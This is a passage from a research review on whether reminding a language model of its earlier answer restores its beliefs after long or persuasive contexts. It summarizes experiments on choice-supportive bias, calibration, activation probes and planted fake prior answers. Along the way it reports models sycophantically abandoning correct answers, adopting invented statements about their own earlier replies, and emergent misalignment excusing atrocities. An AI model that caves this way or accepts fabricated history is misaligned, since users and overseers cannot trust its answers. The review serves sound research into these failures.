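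Training the model on in-character examples also had a small effect. On a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones, scores for the character's false beliefs rose by 0.05. When the researchers objected "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", the trained model stood by only 14.2% of these claims, and it often backed down while staying in character. If a conversation has a similarly shallow effect, even a reminder might be enough to change the model's answer.

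Retraining a model can cause deeper changes. Sturgeon and colleagues also tested emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly much more widely. This training raised the scores of false statements that deny or excuse historical atrocities by 0.28, and the model defended 56% of its false claims across all the topics tested. Unlike retraining, a long context leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it won't necessarily cause a similar shift.

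Other evidence suggests that what the model represents as true does change. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that, on standard truth probes, false facts supplied in a prompt looked more like known truths than known falsehoods. The result on historical characters may differ because those prompts described a person who holds a view rather than asserting the view as fact. Long arguments and nonfiction books often assert views as fact, so both readings may be right, for different kinds of context.

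Both readings also assume that the model had a belief to begin with. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) questions this assumption in its criticism of a guessing-game experiment. Researchers asked a model at several points in the game which secret concept it had chosen at the start. Its answers drifted, and they concluded that its belief about the secret had changed. According to the paper, new input can put a model into a different state without changing any earlier belief. Likewise, the model computes p(y | x, ∅) and p(y | x, c) separately from different contexts, so a difference between them need not mean that a belief changed.

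### Internal changes from turn to turn

If activations mostly reflect the latest message, a reminder at the end of the context has a good chance of affecting them. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) offers some evidence on this. The paper takes a model's average activations when it answers as the default assistant and subtracts the average when it is fully playing other roles. The model's position along the resulting direction shows how assistant-like its current state is. The paper then tracks three models through conversations of up to 15 turns, with another language model playing the user.

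The models stayed close to the assistant end during coding and writing tasks but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The content of the latest user message explained 53–77% of the variation in where the next reply fell along this direction, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that position was from the previous reply's. So the model's position depended more on what the user had just written than on where the model had been before.

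The figure probably overstates the effect of a single message, because users in a therapy conversation keep writing therapy-like messages. The direction also measures how assistant-like a state is, not which answers the model represents as true. Still, the messages that kept models near the assistant end were mostly technical questions and requests for limited tasks, and a survey question with a reminder attached looks much like them.

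The question alone could therefore help bring back the default assistant, which is another reason to test a reminder against the same question without one. But this effect has limits, since Gemma still answered all the chakra questions incorrectly when Lampinen and colleagues asked plain yes/no questions at the end of the conversation.

Probes can also track persuasion over a whole conversation. In *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) trained probes on the activations of Llama 3.2 3B to predict whether the person being persuaded in a transcript would give in. They trained the probes on only about 100 synthetic conversations for each outcome, then applied them after every turn of new conversations.

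The probes predicted the outcome best around the middle of human conversations about donating to charity, and in the last one or two turns of conversations generated by language models. Jaipersaud and colleagues explain that the persuasion takes place at these points, while greetings and farewells are little help in predicting the outcome.

These probes show that Llama's activations can reveal roughly when someone in a text changes their mind, but they do not show that Llama changed its own position. A similar probe trained on a model's own answers could show whether a reminder has an immediate effect and whether that effect lasts into later turns. This new probe would need careful checking, because the existing one makes mistakes. In one conversation, its estimate fell when the person refused to donate but rose again when the speakers wished each other a nice day. A friendly acknowledgment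 of a reminder could cause a similar error.

No published study appears to measure activations before a long context, after it, and again after a prior-belief reminder. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) reports the nearest result. The model's earlier answer stayed in the transcript while the user asked again, and a fixed probe on Qwen2.5 7B followed the answer the model kept rather than the correct one. A higher probe score after a reminder could therefore mean only that the model is repeating its earlier answer.

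## What changes when a model can see its own earlier answer?

When a model can see its earlier answer, it changes that answer less often and gives it a higher probability, even though seeing the answer adds no new information about the question. The best evidence comes from the latitude experiment, in which Kumaran and colleagues either showed models their first answer or hid it before asking again. The experiment used a short piece of advice supporting or opposing the first answer, rather than a long context.

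### How the experiment works

The second prompt repeats the latitude question, followed by either the model's first answer ("a" or "b") or "xx" in place of the answer. If the answer is visible, the user's next message begins "You can see above your original answer to the question." The message then describes another language model that has answered the same question, including that model's accuracy. Before the request for a final answer, the message includes the sentence "You can change your original answer if you want."

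The researchers made up the other model and chose whether its answer agreed with the first answer, opposed it, or appeared only as "xx", which amounts to no advice. They also assigned it an accuracy between 50% (chance) and 100%, in steps of ten percentage points. Gemma 3 12B answered 2,000 questions in each of the experiment's 36 combinations of conditions.

To measure confidence, the researchers took the model's scores (logits) for "a" and "b" immediately after the words "My answer is:" (or "My final answer is:" in the second prompt). They divided these scores by a temperature and applied the softmax formula. They chose the temperature using 40,000 separate questions, of which the model answered 75.6% correctly. They grouped the answers by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with its share of correct answers. At the best temperature, 3.3, the two differed by an average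 of 9 percentage points.

They tracked the model's confidence in its first answer through both prompts, even when its final answer was the other option. This can show support for an answer falling without the answer changing.

### Fewer changed answers and higher confidence

On average, Gemma 3 12B changed 32.5% of its earlier answers when they were hidden and 13.1% when they were visible, but the rates depended heavily on the advice it received. When the advice opposed its answer, it changed 85.0% of hidden answers and 39.2% of visible ones. When the advice agreed, it changed almost none in either case. With no advice, it never changed a visible answer, and the averages imply that it changed about 12% of hidden ones.

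The comparison without advice is the closest to a pure reminder. The model chose its earlier answer again every time when it could see it, and about 88% of the time when the answer was hidden, so seeing it could improve consistency only slightly. In the harder test, where the model received opposing advice, showing the earlier answer cut the change-of-mind rate by more than half, but the model still abandoned that answer in almost two of five cases.

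Seeing the answer also raised the model's confidence in it by about 21 percentage points, after controlling for the type and accuracy of the advice. Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias, a psychology term for holding an answer more firmly because you can see that you chose it. They compare it to an experiment in which people's judgments of the general direction of a field of moving dots biased their later estimates of the exact direction.

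Even though the model never changed its answer, it may still have given the other option some probability. The researchers sampled answers at a temperature of 1 but reported confidence at 3.3, which makes the reported figures much less extreme than the probabilities behind the answers. A reported confidence of 90% corresponds to a 99.93% chance of producing that answer, or about one change in 1,400 trials. When reported confidence is this high, shifts in it barely affect the change-of-mind rate.

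When the earlier answer was hidden and there was no advice, the model's change-of-mind rate fell steadily as its initial confidence rose. A reminder could therefore help most with answers in which the model initially had little confidence.

### Comparison with an ideal Bayesian observer

Some change of mind is reasonable when a reliable adviser disagrees. To work out how much, Kumaran and colleagues compared the model with an ideal observer that follows Bayes' rule. The observer starts with the model's own initial confidence p and receives advice with stated accuracy q. If the advice opposes its answer, its new confidence is

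p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q].

The observer subtracts log[q/(1 − q)] from its initial log-odds when the advice disagrees with its answer, and adds the same amount when the advice agrees, where q is the adviser's accuracy. For example, an observer that is 80% confident and hears an opposing answer from an adviser with 70% accuracy should drop to 63% confidence and keep its answer. It should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own initial confidence.

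When its answer was hidden, Gemma 3 12B switched much more readily than an ideal observer would. With an adviser of 50% accuracy, it was more likely than not to switch unless its initial confidence was above 77%, although advice no better than a coin toss should have had no effect. With advisers of 60% and 70% accuracy, this threshold rose to 92% and 96%, compared with 60% and 70% for an ideal observer. The change was abrupt, with the model nearly always switching below the threshold and mostly keeping its answer above it.

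To summarize the errors in confidence, the researchers grouped trials by the ideal observer's confidence and averaged the difference between the model's final confidence and the ideal. A positive score means the model was overconfident in its first answer, and a negative score means it was underconfident.

| Advice | First answer | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | hidden | 0.001 | −0.079 | −0.154 |
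| None | shown | 0.210 | 0.144 | 0.136 |
| Agreeing | hidden | 0.051 | 0.027 | −0.015 |
| Agreeing | shown | 0.090 | 0.069 | 0.047 |
| Opposing | hidden | −0.300 | −0.338 | −0.312 |
| Opposing | shown | 0.086 | 0.007 | −0.250 |

Without advice, the ideal observer keeps its initial confidence, so the first two rows also measure how closely the model kept its original confidence. Gemma 3 12B's average confidence was almost exactly right when its answer was hidden and 21 points too high when the answer was shown. So when nothing else has shifted the model's confidence, a reminder moves it away from its starting point.

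When the model received opposing advice, its confidence was 30 points too low if its earlier answer was hidden and about 9 points too high if the answer was shown. Showing the answer helped here because the overconfidence it caused offset the model's tendency to give opposing advice too much weight.

The two errors almost canceled for Gemma 3 27B, but GPT-4o's confidence was still 25 points too low. How well the errors cancel depends on the model, and the design gives no reason to expect them to cancel under a different kind of pressure, such as a long book. The scores also average positive and negative errors, so a score near zero can hide large errors on individual questions.

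The ideal observer lowers its confidence when an informative adviser disagrees, so a model with a perfect score in the last row would lower its confidence by the same amount rather than return to its original belief. Similarly, whether a model should return to its pre-context distribution after a long context depends on whether the context contained good evidence.

### How strong is the asymmetry between opposing and agreeing advice?

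When Gemma 3 12B couldn't see its earlier answer, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as it would move the ideal observer's, while agreeing advice moved it only 1.095 times as far. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model is especially sensitive to contradiction. They see this as evidence against a simple account based on sycophancy, the tendency to defer to other people's views, because they would expect a sycophantic model to overweight agreement too.

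Part of this asymmetry may come from measuring shifts in percentage points. A model that starts at 80% can rise by at most 20 points but can fall by 80. Suppose it gives all advice from an 80%-accurate adviser three times the correct weight in log-odds. Opposing advice would then move it from 80% to 6% instead of 50%, a shift 2.5 times as large as it should be. Agreeing advice would move it to 99.6% instead of 94%, a shift only 1.4 times as large as it should be. A model that overweights both kinds of advice equally can therefore produce very different ratios. The measured ratio for agreeing advice is lower than 1.4, so some of the asymmetry may be real, but a comparison in log-odds would be a better test.

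The model also overweighted opposing advice when it could see its earlier answer. After the researchers subtracted the average boost from seeing the answer, opposing advice still moved confidence twice as far as it should have. So seeing the answer mostly added support for the earlier answer, without making the model weigh the advice correctly.

The researchers roughly estimated the size of this added support by fitting a statistical model to a different set of questions, four-option versions of questions from SimpleQA, a difficult factual test. Without advice, seeing the first answer raised the log-odds of the language model's final confidence in it by about 1.4, which multiplies the odds by about four. Confidence that would otherwise end at 50% ends at 80%, and confidence that would end at 70% ends at about 90%. The statistical model also predicted Gemma's confidence well on multiple-choice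 math problems that it had not been fitted to. The total effect of seeing the answer depends on the advice that comes with it. Agreeing advice had much less weight when the language model could see its answer (0.46 against 1.66), probably because confidence was already close to its maximum, and opposing advice had slightly less (2.82 against 3.13).

### Is the model only copying its answer?

A model could keep a visible answer just by copying the letter. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma which of two two-digit numbers was even, a task it always got right. In one condition, they replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed 74.5% of these wrong answers but only 8.8% of its correct ones, so its answers still depended on the question.

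This rules out pure copying, but a weaker tendency to copy could remain. The even-number question provides overwhelming evidence against the wrong letter, whereas on a hard latitude question the evidence for either option is weak, so even a slight tendency to copy the visible letter could decide the answer. Gemma also kept about a quarter of the wrong answers, although the adviser may have endorsed some of them.

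Another possible explanation is that models rely more on text in the context than on knowledge stored in their weights. The researchers tested this by putting a list of 400 invented cities and their latitudes in the prompt, so that everything the model needed was in the context. Gemma still changed its first answer less often when that answer was visible (17.2%) than when it was hidden (33.2%). The paper's text reports no significant difference between this effect and the one in the main experiment, but a figure caption describes this effect as significantly lower. Either way, the effect persisted with hundreds of lines of relevant facts in the prompt, though none of them was an argument against the model's first answer.

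The effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the first answer to another language model, which suggests that whose answer it is matters more than whether one is shown. Kumaran and colleagues argue that models have a drive for self-consistency, or that they treat their own choice as a stand-in for the evidence behind it.

### Results for other models

Four of the five models showed the choice-supportive bias, but it protected their answers from opposing advice to very different degrees. The second column of the table shows how much the overall change-of-mind rate fell when the earlier answer was visible.

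| Model | Fall in changes (points) | Rise in confidence (points) | Changed under opposing advice, hidden | Changed under opposing advice, shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 19.4 | 21 | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16.7 | 18 | 73.8% | 39.2% |
| GPT-4o | 15.3 | 14 | 87.9% | 83.8% |
| o1-preview | 24.5 | not measured | 81.8% | 36.2% |

A test without opposing advice can overstate how well a reminder works. When GPT-4o received no advice, showing it its earlier answer cut its change-of-mind rate from 35.2% to 0.7%. When it received opposing advice, showing the answer changed the rate by only 4 points.

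OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons before it answers, kept its visible answers much more often under opposing advice. When the advice agreed or was absent, Gemma 3 12B never changed a visible answer, but this doesn't generalize, because o1-preview's overall average implies that it changed about 9% of them. The researchers could test o1-preview on only 150 questions per condition and had no access to its token probabilities.

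The fifth model, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, changed its answer more often when the adviser agreed with it (47.2%) than when the adviser disagreed (33.7%), so the researchers did not analyze it further.

### How models evaluate an answer in the context

Dharshan Kumaran, who led the 2025 experiment at Google DeepMind, has since studied verbal confidence, which is how sure a model says it is of an answer when asked. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) examines how Gemma 3 27B and two other models form this confidence.

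Their results suggest that the model evaluates an answer as soon as it is complete and stores the result in the activations at the next token, here a line break. When they transplanted these activations from a low-confidence trial into a high-confidence one, the model reported lower confidence, although the question and answer were unchanged. Changing the activations one token later had no such effect. The stored evaluation also predicted the model's reported confidence better than the probabilities of the answer's tokens did.

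This has a consequence for reminders that nobody seems to have tested. A language model computes each token's activations only from that token and the ones before it. If the original question and answer stay at the top of a transcript, reading a long book afterward doesn't change the evaluation stored after the answer. But a reminder that quotes the answer after the book makes the model evaluate it again, with the whole book in context.

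An answer left in its original place may therefore preserve some information about the model's confidence that the text of a later reminder does not contain. It is unclear whether the model would use that information 80,000 words later. In the debates run by Geng and colleagues, GPT-5 often changed sides even though its earlier arguments were still in the context.

Models sometimes label their own earlier answers as wrong when shown them. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, showed Gemma 3 27B its own answers to trivia questions and asked whether each was correct. It labelled 98% of its correct answers and 68% of its wrong ones as correct. When it answered again, its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. It changed 97% of the wrong answers it had labelled wrong, but only 27% of those it had labelled correct.

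In this experiment, the prompt asked the model to check its answer, whereas the 2025 prompt only allowed it to change its answer. A reminder that asks for a check may therefore preserve fewer answers than one that only states the model's earlier answer. The model was less likely to approve wrong answers that it hadn't generated. This is weak evidence that it favors its own answers, though, because a model's own errors are the wrong answers it finds most plausible.

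### Stated confidence and token probabilities

A user could check whether a reminder has restored a belief by asking the model how confident it is, but *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) gives a reason to be careful with this check. In the study, eight models answered questions and rated their confidence. Each model then saw its answer again and decided whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know".

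Verbal confidence predicted this later decision better than it predicted the answer's correctness, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average. Calibrated token probabilities showed no such gap on average. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe on the activations just after the answer predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.94, before the model had been told it would have to make one. A probe at the end of the question, before the answer, reached only 0.68. Most of the readiness to stand behind an answer thus seems to form after the model gives it.

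If a reminder raises a model's verbal confidence, this may mainly show that the model is more likely to stand by the answer. Token probabilities better measure how the model divides probability among possible answers, at least in models that answer immediately. They are less useful for reasoning models, which resolve much of their uncertainty before giving the final answer. In four of seven comparisons with such models, verbal confidence predicted correctness better than token probabilities did. The 2025 experiment's method therefore doesn't transfer easily to many current models.

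Changes in confidence can also affect what a model does. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) edited Gemma 3 27B's activations to change its confidence. It declined to answer less often when they raised its confidence and more often when they lowered it. They did not test reminders, but if a reminder raises confidence in a similar way, it could lead a model to answer a question it would otherwise have declined, without any new evidence that the answer is right.

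### Effects on other questions

A visible answer can also shift the model's answers to other questions. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, tested 22 models with pairs of yes/no questions about the same subject, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is mainly a hobby. Armstrong made two versions of each conversation, identical except for a single token, by inserting "Yes" or "No" as the model's answer to the first question. Armstrong then measured how much the log-odds of "Yes" on the second question differed between the two versions.

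The first answer changed the probability of "Yes" on the second question by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points in 21 of the models, and by 71 points in the smallest Qwen3 model. The direction of the change varied. In Llama 3.1 8B, a first "Yes" made a second "Yes" more likely for only 19% of pairs. Some of the decreases are reasonable, since a model that calls chess a sport should be somewhat less likely to say it is mainly a hobby. But in one version of Qwen3 4B, the share of pairs with an increase rose from 12% to 81% when Armstrong replaced a system prompt about answering a survey with one about being a helpful assistant, even though the logic of the questions was the same.

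The effect was more uniform inside the models. Armstrong subtracted a model's activations after "No" from its activations after "Yes" to get a direction that represents the answer. Removing one such direction, shared across topics, eliminated at least 83% of the effect in every model. Models varied in how they used this information when they answered the second question. Fine-tuning models to follow instructions increased the share of questions on which the direction pushed the second answer the opposite way.

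Armstrong's results suggest that any test that reminds a model of one answer and then asks related questions needs a careful baseline. Reminding a model of its answer about plastics might shift its answer on recycling fees in either direction, even when no book has changed its views. Armstrong chose the first answers instead of letting the models generate them, and the conversations contained no long context.

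### From a line of advice to a long context

The 2025 experiment is strong evidence that a model is more likely to repeat its earlier answer when that answer is visible. It is weaker evidence about reminders after a long context, because the experiment used a line of advice, which differs from a book in several ways.

The advice contains an answer and an accuracy figure but no arguments. The accuracy figure makes the Bayesian comparison possible because it determines how far an ideal observer should move. A conservative book comes with no such figure, so we can't calculate in the same way whether a model has moved too far after reading one. The questions paired with the advice also have correct answers, unlike most of the political questions used by Geng and colleagues.

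The order is also different. In the experiment, the model sees its first answer and then the opposing advice, immediately before it answers again. When a reminder follows a book, the opposing material comes first and the model's own answer comes last. If models give extra weight to whatever comes last, a late reminder could work better than the 39.2% figure suggests, but it would have to outweigh tens of thousands of words instead of one sentence.

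The source of the opposing view also matters. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026), models received conflicting advice from a human and another language model. When the prompt described the human as an expert, 81% to 95% of the answers that models changed moved to the human's side, depending on the set of questions. The share was below 40% when the prompt described the human as a friend. The fictitious adviser in the latitude experiment was another language model, so a text by a respected author might be harder to resist.

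It is also unclear whether models overweight opposing evidence in general. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) reports that models came close to Bayesian updating by default, though with predictable deviations, in a three-round game about convicting a defendant. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models' updates became less Bayesian as interactions grew longer, so results from two short prompts may not hold at the end of a long conversation.

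The visible answer in the latitude experiment was also only a letter. In a real transcript, a model often sees its reasoning as well, which gives it arguments to weigh against the new material. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) uses a design that can separate the effect of seeing the answer from that of seeing the reasoning. Before giving the model advice, it shows the model's full reasoning and answer, the answer alone, the same text attributed to another participant, or filler of the same length with no answer in it. It also repeats each version without the advice. Adding a long book before the second question would make this a direct test of prior-belief reminders, with most of the necessary controls already in place.

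## What if the answer in the reminder is wrong, or was never given?

In the main latitude experiment, the visible answer was the one the model had given. Reminders in ordinary use may be less accurate. Software can summarize an early reply badly, a user can misremember it, or someone can invent a reply the model never gave. If a model follows an invented reminder as readily as a real one, its return to the reminded answer is not evidence that it has recovered an earlier belief. A reminder can also accurately repeat a wrong answer, in which case restoring the original belief also restores the error.

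A model often can't detect an invented reminder, because it has no record of its earlier answers outside the context. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* demonstrates this with a game in which researchers showed a model ten numbered options and told it to choose one secretly. Its later answers were spread across all ten, because no choice existed until the model wrote one down. When the context contained a secret choice, the model assigned it about 99.9% probability.

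### Planting an answer

Wang and Koch tested invented reminders on eight models and 78 moral dilemmas, such as whether a hospital short of beds should first treat a young adult or a parent of three. They measured each model's probabilities over the seven-point scale. In a separate prompt, they presented the dilemma again with a planted answer, which is an answer attributed to the model that it never gave: "Note that your previous answer to this question was: 3." The model had to reply with a digit and justify it in a sentence or two.

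Other prompts kept the planted position but attributed it to the user, to another AI assistant or to "some people". Another told the model to consider the position and "evaluate it carefully". The researchers counted the planted position as adopted if it became more probable than the model's original top answer. A third position could still be more probable than both, so adoption doesn't always mean the model would choose the planted position.

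The table shows the percentage of trials in which each model adopted the planted position.

| Model | Model's own answer | User's answer | Another AI's answer | "Some people" | Instruction to consider it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.7 | 44.1 | 17.2 | 29.0 | 75.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.7 | 60.8 | 48.8 | 36.3 | 54.5 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 61.2 | 46.6 | 89.5 |
| Phi-4 | 17.6 | 17.6 | 10.2 | 30.2 | 96.6 |
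| GPT-5.4 | 12.4 | 10.7 | 7.9 | 7.3 | 84.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 19.9 | 14.1 | 10.3 | 9.0 | 53.2 |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 41.6 | 12.8 | 13.9 | 28.4 | 73.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.6 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.8 | 53.8 |

GPT-4o adopted an invented answer about five times as often when it was presented as GPT-4o's own as when it was attributed to another AI. This fits the latitude experiment, where Kumaran and colleagues found that a visible answer no longer swayed the model once the prompt attributed it to a different model. Every model adopted an answer more often when it was presented as the model's own than when it came from another AI, though for GPT-5.4 the difference was under five points.

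The gap between the first three models and the other five is harder to interpret. Wang and Koch describe it as a difference between older and newer models, but Phi-4 came out in 2024 and DeepSeek-V3.2 in 2025. The two groups also faced different tests. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers planted only positions that the model had originally given a probability above 0.01%. The trial counts imply that GPT-4o received 145 such positions per wording, while GPT-5.4 received all 468 (six for each dilemma), including some to which it had given practically no probability. Most models more readily adopted positions they had originally given more probability, so GPT-5.4 probably looks more resistant than it would have on GPT-4o's trials. Comparisons between columns within one row don't have this problem.

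The last column gives the results when the prompt told the model to consider a position but not to choose it. GPT-5.4 still adopted the position in 84.8% of these trials, and Phi-4 in 96.6%. A prompt such as "carefully consider your earlier answer, which was 3" combines a reminder with this kind of instruction, so if the model answers 3 again, the instruction alone might explain it.

### Does the word "your" matter?

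An invented reminder gives a number and attributes it to the model, and the number alone might move the answer. To separate the two effects, Wang and Koch tested four models on 20 of the dilemmas with the line "An earlier response to this question was: X". They also tested lines that included either "Note that" or "your", but not both.

The result is clearest for Qwen-3.7-Max, which adopted the planted position in 32.5% of trials with the full reminder, 35.8% with "your" but no "Note that", and 10.0% with the neutral line. Most of the effect for Qwen therefore comes from attributing the position to the model. GPT-5.4-mini adopted the planted position slightly more often with the neutral line (23.3%) than with the full reminder (19.2%), so for this model, mentioning an answer was enough to produce the whole effect.

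GPT-4o shows the largest difference, adopting the planted position in 80.6% of trials with the reminder and 10.8% with the neutral line. But the first figure comes from only 31 trials, all with planted positions that had passed the probability filter, while the second comes from 120 trials that covered all six alternatives for each dilemma. Because both the wording and the planted positions changed, the effect of "your" is probably smaller than 70 points. It is unlikely to be zero, because on the same 31 trials GPT-4o adopted only 29.0% of answers attributed to the user and 12.9% of those attributed to another AI.

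An answer can also be planted as a fake turn in the transcript. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for a yes-or-no stance on 56 controversial claims, 50 times each. They then asked again with the opposite stance already in the context. When the opposite stance appeared as the assistant's earlier reply, 28% of answers went against the model's usual stance, compared with 18% when it appeared as the user's opinion and below 5% with no added stance. These models are newer than GPT-4o, so susceptibility to an invented answer isn't limited to the models at the top of the table.

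### Following a reminder or recovering a belief

These results make a successful reminder harder to interpret. Suppose a model answers 6 on the seven-point scale, reads a long book, and then answers 4. If reminding it of the 6 brings its answer back to 6, the model may have recovered something that produced its original answer, or it may give whatever number the reminder contains.

A planted answer can separate these explanations. After the same book, the experimenter falsely reminds the model that it answered 2, which is as far from the 4 as the original 6 was. If the model moves to 2 as often as it moves to 6, the wording of the reminder explains the return. If it returns to 6 much more often, something besides the reminder favors the 6, presumably the training that produced it. The equal distance matters because most of the models adopted nearby positions more easily.

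The adoption rates roughly indicate how informative a plain reminder test would be without this control. GPT-4o adopts an invented answer in about 90% of trials even when no book has weakened its original one, so a 90% restoration rate would be almost no evidence about its earlier belief. The same rate would be much better evidence in GPT-5.4, which is more resistant to invented answers. But that resistance could also mean that GPT-5.4 gives little weight to any statement about its earlier answers, in which case a true reminder might not restore much either.

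Wang and Koch also ran control trials in which they gave models their real answers without an argument. Those trials could have helped here, but the paper reports no results for them.

### Reminders against arguments

Wang and Koch also paired reminders with opposing short arguments, using an argument for the original answer when the reminder was false and an argument for a different answer when it was true.

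In the first test, the prompt repeated the planted answer and then gave a one- or two-sentence argument for the model's original position. In trials where the model had earlier adopted the planted answer, five models still favored it 26–31% of the time, Phi-4 42%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 47% and Qwen-2.5 86%. The brief argument therefore outweighed the false reminder more than half the time in every model except Qwen-2.5.

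Wang and Koch interpret the surviving cases as a commitment effect, in which the model defends a position because it adopted that position a round earlier. However, the second prompt was a new call that didn't include the model's first reply. The only trace of commitment was the planted line, repeated word for word. The experiment therefore measures how well such a line withstands an argument, and provides no evidence that adopting an answer makes a model less likely to abandon it.

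In the reverse test, the prompt gave the model's real answer, then a two-sentence argument for a position on the opposite side of the scale. The original answer lost 28 to 48 percentage points of probability on average, depending on the model. A true reminder therefore doesn't prevent even a short argument from shifting the model's answer. The researchers didn't run the same arguments without the reminder, so they can't say how much larger the loss would have been.

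Much of this lost probability went to answers other than the one the argument supported. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 saw an argument for a position four points away, its original answer lost about 35 percentage points, but the position it argued for gained almost nothing. Many of the answers that gained were between the two. A reminder test that tracks only the original answer and the book's preferred answer could miss most of such a shift.

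A third study put a model's first answer and its reasons into the transcript of a group discussion with three other copies of the same model, and labeled the answer as the model's own. When all three copies argued against it, the five more capable models ended with less than 50% on their original answer in 41.5% of trials, compared with 91.5% for Phi-4 and Qwen-2.5. When one copy took the model's side, the figures fell to 7.3% and 69.1%. Models seem much more likely to keep a visible first answer if something else in the context supports it, but this study also had no version with the first answer hidden.

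### When the real answer is still in the transcript

An invented reminder is easier to reject if the context also contains the real answer. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 15 models compare pairs of chatbot responses, choose the better one, and explain why. The next message misstated the choice and asked the model to justify it. For example, if the model had chosen Response B, the message congratulated it on preferring A and asked what made A stronger. The model's first reply stayed in the context. Wu borrowed the method from choice-blindness experiments, in which people often fail to notice that an experimenter has swapped their choice.

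Nine models accepted the false statement in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six accepted it in 4–33%. In one example, DeepSeek-V3 first criticized Response A as unhelpful and vague, then praised it as focused and clear after the false statement. People in a separate experiment missed 91% of 200 swaps, but they had no transcript to consult and the page showed only the swapped response.

Giving reasons in the first reply helped models reject false statements. When that reply contained only the chosen letter, four models accepted significantly more false statements, and DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. The letter still contradicted the false statement, so a record of the answer alone may not be enough to stop a model from accepting it. Six models rejected almost all false statements with or without the reasons.

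Wu also reports that models were more likely to accept a false statement when their original preference was weak. This is plausible, but Wu measured strength indirectly, labeling a preference strong if it matched the response that human raters had chosen, without measuring the model's own probabilities.

In another condition, the message correctly stated the model's choice, then added that the user thought the other response was much better and that the model should reconsider. Across 13 models, the median switching rate was 91.4%. Most models gave way to this mild disagreement even though they could also see their original answer and reasons, so forgetting what they had answered was not their main difficulty.

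### True reminders of wrong answers

Even when a reminder accurately states the model's original answer, keeping that answer helps only if it was correct. Tran studied this with factual questions, separating whether the user asks again, agrees or objects in a follow-up message from what answer, if any, the message contains. In the main experiment, Qwen2.5 7B answered 200 trivia questions, 119 of them correctly. Tran then continued the same conversations with different second messages, always leaving the first answer in the transcript.

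| Second message | Wrong answers corrected (of 81) | Correct answers lost (of 119) |
|---|---|---|
| Request to answer again | 0 | 5 |
| "Yes, that's correct" and a request to answer again | 2 | 8 |
| Model's own answer, repeated and called correct | 0 | 2 |
| Objection with no alternative | 12 | 71 |
| Correct answer | 57 | 10 |
| Objection and correct answer | 65 | 15 |
| Wrong answer | 1 | 77 |
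| Objection and wrong answer | 0 | 30 |

The prompt in the third row is close to a prior-belief reminder because the user restates the model's answer, but the user also endorses it. This prompt preserved slightly more correct answers than simply asking again, and it corrected no errors. Asking again changed whether the answer was correct in only 5 of 200 cases, so the restatement had little room to help.

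A new answer had a much larger effect, whether or not it was right. The model corrected 57 of its 81 errors when the user gave the correct answer with no objection or explanation, and it abandoned 77 of its 119 correct answers when the user gave a wrong one. An objection with no alternative answer mostly made the model abandon correct answers. Some correct answers appear lost after the user supplied a correct answer only because the automatic scoring sometimes missed a change from one acceptable form to another.

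The pattern also held for other messages and models. Across Tran's other full-size tests, which mostly used models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, giving the correct answer fixed at least four times as many errors as re-asking or agreeing. With 27 everyday paraphrases, an average of 2.6% of items changed from wrong to correct when the message contained no answer, compared with 27.5% when it contained the correct one. "I think you might be off" did about as badly as the other messages without an answer.

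These results suggest that after a model has read a long book, the answer named in a reminder will matter more than the tone of the prompt. They also suggest that a reminder naming the wrong answer could hurt about as much as one naming the right answer helps. But the conversations in Tran's study were short and covered facts the models could often recall, so the effects may be larger or smaller after 80,000 words of argument.

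### Errors that survive

Tran then examined the 81 errors that Qwen2.5 7B had repeated when asked again. Asking further corrected one of them by the third turn and three by the tenth. Asking in a fresh chat corrected none. Letting the model abstain didn't help either. It abstained on 94% of these questions and got the rest wrong, but it also abstained on 62% of questions it had been getting right. When the user stated the correct answer, the model fixed 75–95% of the errors, depending on the wording.

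The fresh-chat result is expected because Tran always took the model's most probable next token, so the same question in an empty context should produce the same answer. It still shows that these errors come from the pre-context distribution rather than the conversation. In these cases, clearing the context would perfectly restore the model's original belief, but that belief would still be false.

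Tran fixed the design and success criteria of two further rounds of tests in advance. They covered another 230 persistent errors from Qwen2.5 7B and 61 to 160 from each of three other models. Under the main scoring method, every message that didn't give an answer corrected fewer than 15% of the errors. The most effective was a turn in which the user said they didn't know, which corrected about 10% for Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 32B. Under a stricter reading of the answers, Llama's figure was exactly 15%, but some of those answers had been correct all along.

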